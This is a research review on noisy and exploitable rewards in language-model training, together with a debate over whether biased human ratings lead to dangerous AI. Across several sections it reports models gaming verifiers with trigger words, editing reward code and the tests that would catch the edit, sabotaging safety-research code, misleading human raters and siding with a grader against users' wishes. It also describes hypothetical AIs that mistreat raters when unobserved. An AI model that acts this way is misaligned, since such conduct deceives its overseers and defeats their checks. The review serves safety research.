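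In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a similar correction and a second one that requires only the false-negative rate. Engineers can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected responses to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

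Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. When the answer key itself contained the model's own typical mistakes, the second correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

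## Consistent errors in the rewards of reinforcement learning

Random errors in the rewards mostly cancel out, but a systematic error rewards the same kind of wrong response every time. The harm depends on what the model already tends to write.

### Why random rewards seemed to help

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the random-reward experiment mentioned in the previous section. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

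| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | the same, but only on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss has a J of zero, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain from training on such rewards to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Starting the model's answers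 with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training. The Llama models had no such useful tendency to strengthen, and the same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards on the Qwen model to clipping, which limits how much each round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 or fall to 0.008 before its updates stop. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping never stops its upward updates. Random rewards would then make likely tokens slightly more likely, and the model would do more of what it already did. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

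Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. Their better evidence comes from runs with the same model, in which clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens and accuracy often improved without it. They also calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. This is weaker evidence because the rest of the update is random and mostly cancels out, while the effect of clipping always points the same way. By the square-root rule, a consistent push overtakes random ones 17 times its size after about 300 responses, and each training step in this experiment used about 2,000.

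Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the run became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B model. To explain this, Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage the correct responses lose when coin tosses replace correct rewards. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is small when nearly all are correct. But correct rewards would have given those responses the same amount of advantage, so with random rewards their average advantage is zero, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula explains why random rewards disrupt a strong model less, but not why they would improve it.

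The model may also have memorised the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which also counts rewards for format and for wrong answers as spurious, proposes that this kind of training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The Llama result is only weak evidence against this, because Chen and colleagues write that both the starting model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

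Part of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a model's score when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues offer some support in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reporting that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

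*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a maths problem. The rewards were equally uninformative in both cases, so the difference must come from the behaviour that the instruction brought out.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but in all these explanations the gain comes from the model or the test, not from the rewards.

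### Wrong answers the model already favours

The "incorrect answer" reward is a systematic error, unlike coin-toss rewards, which don't depend on the answer key. The key lists the same wrong answer every time a problem comes up. The reward's gain of 24.1 points seemed to show that a key full of wrong answers was nearly as good as a correct one.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key. In a first sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different notation. Zhu and Kang used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer and another model to compare notations, and they inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly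 wrong answers because they were correct, which left 12,769 problems.

They then trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the answers that really were wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

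Zhu and Kang go too far in concluding that earlier claims of robustness are invalid. Errors in the answer key can't explain the effect of random rewards, which don't use the key. Even the model trained entirely on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

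When the answer key lists only wrong answers, no correct response is rewarded, so J is below zero and the theory of random errors predicts that accuracy will collapse. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why it didn't. First, many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Second, a response can earn a reward only if it states a readable answer.

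When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model. Responses rarely match a random key, and one that does is almost certainly wrong. GRPO then gives that response a very large advantage, about 3.9 if it is the only match among 16 responses.

A model's own errors are easy to reinforce because it already makes them often. Suppose it answers a problem with "12" in 40% of its attempts and with the correct "15" in 15%. A key that lists "12" rewards 40% of its responses, while a correct key rewards only 15%. Each update with the wrong key makes "12" more likely, so the model writes "15" less often and has fewer chances to learn that it is right. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". In their runs, the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct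 one, and the model's responses became less varied.

The wrong answers in this experiment came from the model's own majority votes, which makes the loop as strong as possible. Human mistakes may differ from the model's. To test their effect, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases with reference queries written by people. They checked 600 of its training questions by hand and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on corrected questions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original data.

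"Destructive" seems a strong word for that loss, given that most of the reference queries were wrong. A wrong query may still return the right result in some cases, or be wrong in a way that few of the model's own queries match. But the loss is large enough to justify checking the data, and the previous section's correction for known error rates did not reliably reduce it.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

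An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the model can learn to bring about. For example, if a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to use that word. The verifier can then be wrong on every problem, whereas a wrong answer in the answer key affects only one.

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums like "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", which a program can always solve correctly. They built these errors into the verifier and trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used new problems, with four responses per problem. The table gives the share of new problems that the trained models solved in one attempt.

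| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
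| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the outcomes of reward errors as delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mainly delayed learning. When correct answers were rejected because they contained a formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and then learned as usual.

The tolerance for approximate answers produced a plateau because, within about 50 steps, the verifier accepted nearly everything the model wrote, right or wrong, which made most advantages zero. The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The model added it to the start of mostly sound calculations, so it kept its arithmetic ability but stopped improving. With sixteen attempts at each, this Qwen model still solved 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained one.

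The word "python" led to collapse because the models worked differently when they used it. They wrote something like a Python program, followed by an invented output, instead of just adding the word to a normal calculation. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the model gave −33.0534. Every such response earned a reward, so the models unlearned the arithmetic they had started with.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses just for containing "python", and this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was more often right when it wrote code. The same reward can therefore improve one model and make another worse, depending on whether the behaviour it encourages correlates with correct answers in that model.

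Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They grade the responses with a correct verifier, compute each response's advantage as in GRPO, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = (sum of true advantages of responses with the trigger) / (number of responses with the trigger)

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so each correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If four responses contain the trigger and three of those are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If only one of the four is correct, it is −0.5.

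To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
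| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding a phrase that tends to appear in correct answers leads to a plateau whether the phrase is common or rare at the start, because the phrase becomes more common as the model learns to answer correctly. Rewarding a phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers leads to collapse if the phrase is common at the start. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. If such a phrase is rare at the start, the model mostly learns to answer correctly before it gets much reward for the phrase, and the phrase becomes even rarer.

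A behaviour's frequency matters partly because an update strengthens the behaviour more when the model shows it more often. If two behaviours earn the same reward, training tends to widen the gap between how often the model shows the more common one and how often it shows the other.

The trigger also has to be rewarded as reliably as a correct answer for accuracy to collapse completely. When "python" was rewarded only 80% of the time, accuracy fell only partway, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word at all. A correct answer always received the full reward, so at 50% it earned twice as much on average as the word alone.

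Some errors are hard for a model to trigger. A verifier that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths mostly delayed learning, because the models had trouble controlling the length of their responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so an error triggered by that word had no effect on it, although the same error ruined the other two models.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

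Before training, the models seldom wrote "python" in response to a sum, so a test of the verifier would have found few false positives. The error rate rose because the models changed during training. A verifier can therefore have a J close to 1 when measured before training and still cause a collapse.

Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and made it accept errors in only one direction. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B.

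If the correct answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model with imprecise arithmetic does best to aim for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, because a model aiming for 100 may land slightly below it and earn nothing. A verifier that wrongly accepts answers on only one side of the correct one therefore pushes the model away from it.

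False negatives can be far more common without doing lasting harm. In one test, the verifier rejected every response in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. This works only if the model can find some correct response that the verifier accepts, so a model would learn nothing about a field in which the verifier rejected every answer.

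Occasional use of a correct verifier helps. When it graded one step in ten, the plateaus largely turned into delays. The collapse with "python" still happened, but more slowly. Preventing it required the correct verifier at every second step.

Even then, the model kept using the trigger in most cases, but it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which both verifiers accepted. Once the flawed verifier accepted every response, it had no further effect, and the model learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. The remedy is therefore affordable when correct grading is possible but expensive, as with expert review. However, it doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour, which matters if the trigger is more harmful than a stray word.

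### Flawed tests in real training

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that were easy to study, and the flaws in real verifiers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the flaws in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A separate project, MBPP+, has added about 105 tests per task.

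Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, basing the reward on either the original tests or the additional ones. He ran each version five times and had published his plan and criteria in advance. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, graded with the additional tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74).

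Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that 47.6% were wrong. In most of the other cases, the additional tests or the time limit were at fault. The share of rewards that went to such programs did not grow during training, so the model wasn't learning to exploit flaws in the original tests.

The likely reason is that the flaws have little in common. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task won't pass the tests for another, whereas "Certainly" worked on every problem. The wrong programs also varied within a task, and on the task with the most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output from the models before training, which suggests that the tests merely failed to correct mistakes the model already made. When a right and a wrong program both pass, they earn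 the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favour either. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so some pressure towards wrong code remained.

This result is only partly reassuring. Both versions improved by just 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so bad tests had little learning to spoil. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be at least a quarter of that gain. The models were also small (the two others that Zhang tested had 1 and 1.3 billion parameters), and a more capable model or a longer run might find flaws in the tests that these did not.

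A check that takes little compute can locate such flaws before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives.

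Models can exploit some other flaws in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles where the model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only how the model classifies particular examples. Models trained on this reward often listed the classifications without giving a rule. Like a trigger word, this shortcut works on every puzzle.

Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. They tend to err by accepting responses they should reject, and some can be led to approve responses that contain no real answer. Models trained against such judges have sometimes learned to produce almost nothing but these empty responses. Larger judges aren't reliably harder to fool, and retraining a judge on its known failures reduces the problem without eliminating it.

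Programs that compare answers with a key by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually differing from the key in language, format or notation. Correcting such errors raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%, so naturally occurring false negatives also reduce accuracy, though modestly.

### What the type of error explains

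Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the type of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. If the model can exploit false positives, its performance may plateau or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't learn to trigger have limited effects or gradually lower accuracy.

The type of error explains several apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive", but Plesner's group mainly studied random flips and Zhu and Kang studied fixed wrong answers. Corrections for known error rates likewise help with random flips but fail when the answer key is full of the model's own mistakes.

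The line between errors that a model can exploit and errors that it can't is not clear-cut. Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong answers as errors that the model can't exploit, yet the model earned two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct answers. But it couldn't earn reward the same way on new problems. Whether an exploit works on new problems may be the more useful distinction, because it would also explain why flawed tests for individual tasks did so little harm while rewarding a single word ruined a model.

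It is also hard to tell in advance whether a model will find an error. Conditional advantage and initial frequency predicted this well, but only for short phrases in one arithmetic task. Computing the conditional advantage requires a correct verifier, and anyone who has one for the whole task doesn't need the flawed one. Correct verdicts on a few hundred sampled responses might be enough for a rough estimate, but they would miss behaviours the model hasn't discovered yet. Gupta and Joshi note that there is no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

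The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which is known to behave unusually under random rewards. Most used mathematical tasks and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from a single run. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. The review, which covers work up to September 2026, found no studies that trained models with flawed verifiers on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

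## The argument that biased human ratings produce dangerous AI

A model that learns to exploit flaws in a verifier could also learn to exploit flaws in people's judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that this would be fatal if the model were powerful enough. Point 20 of his list rests on three premises:

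1. Human raters make errors that are regular and predictable.
2. A model that fits their ratings well learns those errors.
3. Maximising the learned target hard enough is disastrous.

Yudkowsky argues that whatever best predicts the ratings must also predict the raters' mistakes, and so must give high scores to responses that fool them. He regards this as a fact about people that a better training algorithm would not change. He claims that disaster would follow if a system were to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what raters reward, and he argues about what training really produces in other points on the list.

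Zack M. Davis raised the objection from label noise in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, his 2024 dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia finds the argument about biased ratings plausible as philosophy. But she points out that networks can learn to recognize digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings would cause more than "a small performance reduction". Read literally, her objection denies that a model that fits the ratings must learn their errors. Doomimir never answers it in the dialogue, and the debate continued in the comments.

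John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied there that the digit experiment stopped at a tie between the correct label and a wrong one, where accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where most raters make the same mistake, and Wentworth expected a network to learn that mistake. Krestnikov's models later learned a false rule when it outnumbered the correct one.

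Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disagreed. Labeling some ones as sevens is a regular, easily described error, yet such errors barely affected accuracy until they were almost as common as correct labels. He counted this as evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. Wentworth answered that accuracy depends only on the network's top answer, so a network can learn the error while its accuracy hardly changes.

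Wentworth is right that the experiment did not test the disputed case. Turner's point still limits the argument, because a systematic error changes the model's answers only if it is also the most common label for some kind of input the model can recognise.

They also disagreed about the experiments in which a strong "student" model learns from a weak "teacher" model's labels. Wentworth estimated from the published charts that on one set of language tasks the student got about 34% of all questions wrong, including 28% on which it repeated its teacher's mistake. Another commenter objected that two models can make the same mistake independently because a question is hard. Turner added that larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

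### How much reliability is enough

In a separate comment on the dialogue, a reader accepts that networks tolerate noise but denies that they tolerate enough of it. The reader argues that 90% accuracy is respectable for recognizing digits but far too low for a powerful system that people use a vast number of times.

Suppose a system takes a million consequential actions, each with an independent chance p of causing a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster altogether is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is above 99% only if p is below about one in a hundred million. No label-noise experiment comes close to testing that level of reliability. However, a classifier's error rate isn't an estimate of p, since most mistakes are harmless.

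Another commenter questioned whether the errors would be independent. A system that can reflect on its own decisions might notice one that differs sharply from the rest and look for the mistake. The amount of error its goals could contain would matter more, because goals affect every decision. The commenter was more worried about systems that can't reflect. But reflection helps mainly with isolated errors, because a system that checks its plans against a mistaken goal will approve the plans that serve that goal.

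### The rating process as a goal

Eli Tyre and Wentworth had already discussed Yudkowsky's point at length in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. He would expect it to lose some value where it is wrong.

Wentworth agrees that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. If the reward model's score is within ε of the true value for every possible response, choosing the highest-scoring response loses at most 2ε, because the best response can be scored at most ε too low and the chosen one at most ε too high. If the error is small only on average, the loss has no such limit, because the highest score may belong to one of the rare responses that the reward model gets badly wrong.

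Wentworth thinks human ratings are badly wrong in many situations, including everyday ones. For someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line, the lines may make up only 30% of the memory. People also misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. A system that mildly optimised such ratings would give people a life that they rate highly but don't much enjoy.

Tyre then asks whether a trillion examples of happy situations would teach an AI a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth thinks the AI would form such a concept even without labels, but that a different concept would drive its behaviour. Whenever happiness and high ratings conflict during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward, so training favours a model that pursues them.

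Such a model could generalise in several ways once it is deployed and powerful. It might stage the few snapshots of the world that a hypothetical rater would see and neglect everything else. It might lock the real raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or fill the database of ratings with approvals.

Tyre objects that training would penalise this behaviour, since a model that mistreated raters in a simulation would get a terrible score. Wentworth replies that a model with an accurate picture of its training would leave the simulated raters alone because the real raters were watching. The same reasoning would favour mistreating the real raters when the model could. The model would need to know that it is in training, which researchers call situational awareness, but it would not have to plan beyond the current task or set out to deceive anyone. In the comments on *The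 Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue by Davis, a reader complains that the series says too little about this step.

Tyre's better reply is that early in training, a model can't predict its raters in detail but can learn that hurting people is bad, and this simpler rule might persist through later training. He recognises that this requires just the right amount of generalisation. The model has to generalise from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to a rule against harming people, but not as far as "do whatever the raters approve of". The argument doesn't establish how far a real model would generalise.

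### Which errors raters share

Raters do share some errors. They prefer long answers and agreement, as described earlier, and they also prefer confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive the responses were and found that crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones.

In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Wentworth lists cases where people would make the same mistake because they all lack the same information. Raters may believe a popular falsehood, reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check, or prefer a product that works well now but does great harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. Hiring more raters wouldn't help in any of these cases.

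Raters don't even need poor judgment to make such errors, if they see only part of what the model did. Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which one of them discusses in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. For any way of behaving,

average rating = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

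Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest average rating, but a better one is available. Then raters overestimate that behaviour more than they would the best one, or underestimate it less.

An assistant that installs software illustrates both possibilities. Say that working openly has a true value of 5, but raters who see a few harmless warnings underestimate it by 1, so it gets a rating of 4. Hiding error messages might have a true value of 3 but get a rating of 5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Wasting effort to prove how well it has worked might have a true value and a rating of 4.5, which is also higher than 4. They call this overjustification, and it is a much milder problem.

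The premise that raters err predictably is therefore the best supported of the three. It is less clear how serious their shared errors are. Many are matters of style, and in the small study by Yeh and colleagues, most disagreement between annotators came from differing tastes and standards. Better tools can also reduce shared errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers. Such tools help with errors that a careful reader could find, but not with those that nobody knows how to check.

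### The intended rule, the errors or the rater

"Learning the raters' errors" can mean two things. A model might pick up bad habits, such as flattery, or it might learn to predict the rater and act on the prediction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, drew a related distinction in *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015), which Davis's dialogue cites. If a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple", a system that has learned to predict human labels might call it an apple, but one that has learned what apples look like won't.

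Most ordinary training examples can't distinguish these possibilities, because they lead to the same behaviour until something changes.

| What the model has learned | Where raters made a familiar error in training | Where there is a new way to fool them | When it learns that the grader's wishes have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | answers correctly | answers correctly | keeps to the rule |
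| The rule plus bad habits | repeats the error | usually misses the opportunity | keeps its habits |
| To predict the grader | repeats the error | uses the opportunity | follows the grader |

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment like the one the last column suggests. They took versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

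This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards the last row of the table, but it is not enough to support Yudkowsky's argument. The researchers told the models what the grader wanted, so the models did not have to work out a rater's blind spots. The result also comes from one run, and siding with a grader is far less extreme than seizing control of one.

In earlier work at Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would interfere with the reward itself. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model without this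 training never changed the reward code in 100,000 attempts. Training on small exploits can therefore lead to serious ones, though it rarely did in this experiment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The effect of rewarding an error evidently depends on the context as well as the error.

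Turner rejects the idea that a model must adopt what its training rewards as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, and these need not involve any thought of reward. A model rewarded for honest answers may just become more honest. This contradicts the strong form of the premise about learning, that the model learns to pursue ratings as such. The results from o3 are evidence against Turner's view as a prediction about long reinforcement learning, but they don't refute his description of the mechanism. Even on his account, if a model sometimes reasons about its grader and earns more reward as a result, training will make that reasoning more frequent.

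### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The label-noise experiments test a network on a fixed set of inputs. If raters misjudge one response in a thousand, a model that copies their ratings will misjudge about one in a thousand on a fixed set. But optimisation selects the responses with the highest ratings, so rare errors have far more influence.

Suppose one response in a thousand is a fabrication so convincing that raters prefer it to everything else. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far the resulting behaviour is from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n.

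| Responses sampled | Chance that the winner is a fabrication | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. This is the main reason why tolerance to label noise doesn't carry over to optimised ratings.

Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). As they optimised a model harder against their reward model, people liked its summaries more at first, then less. The most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

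Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters and called its verdict the gold score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a language model against these. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed

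best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and the whole gain is gone at d = 4. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so it gives no warning. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, at least between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

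In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed rewards in tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one, and in some tasks their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar newer methods. Quality sometimes began to fall before the end of the first epoch.

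Combining several reward models helps if their errors differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with 25% of the preference labels flipped. Scoring each response cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score from several reward models, practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that some exploits survive because all the reward models make the same mistake. As in classification, random label flips are easier to overcome than shared errors.

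How often extreme errors occur also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If very large errors are sufficiently rare and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality. If they are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to fall into the first case, though they warn that future sources of reward may not.

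Most of these experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its raters. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the ratings it predicts are a substitute for what people want. Wentworth made the same criticism of the summarisation experiment, which couldn't detect cases where the ratings were wrong because its final judges were also human raters.

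Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that second gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They trained models with standard methods on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead, some learned to invent or select evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

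### From worse answers to disaster

In these experiments, over-optimisation produced poor summaries and misplaced trust. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a much greater loss. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed one way this could happen in theory. They studied a system that maximises some of the things people care about and ignores others that depend on the same limited resources, and gave conditions under which continued optimisation makes the overall result arbitrarily bad.

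Suppose a system divides 10 units of effort between how good its work looks, x, and how safe it is, y, and that the true value is ln x + ln y. An even split gives 3.2. If ratings depend only on x, optimising for them moves effort from safety to appearance. Mild optimisation does little harm in this example, since putting 9 units into appearance still gives 2.2. Extreme optimisation is far worse, because the value is −2.3 at 9.99 units and falls without limit as y approaches zero.

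The example assumes that value can fall without limit and that the system can drive safety to zero. A chatbot that writes summaries can't do that, however hard its developers optimise it. For a disaster to happen, the system must also have enough power over the world to take the harmful options that raters would miss, and people must be unable to stop it in time. Point 20 doesn't establish either condition. Yudkowsky argues for both elsewhere in his list, so his conclusion depends on those arguments too.

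### Replies from optimists

Davis's most general reply is that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, before anyone rates their answers. They already have concepts such as honesty, and a modest amount of feedback may be enough to select the right one. On this view, a model can fit the ratings without learning their errors, and the strong students that surpassed weak teachers are some evidence for this. Wentworth counters that the same text teaches a model a lot about how people are fooled. Davis was also writing in early 2024, when reinforcement learning was usually a light final adjustment. Developers now use far more of it to train reasoning models, which weakens the reply.

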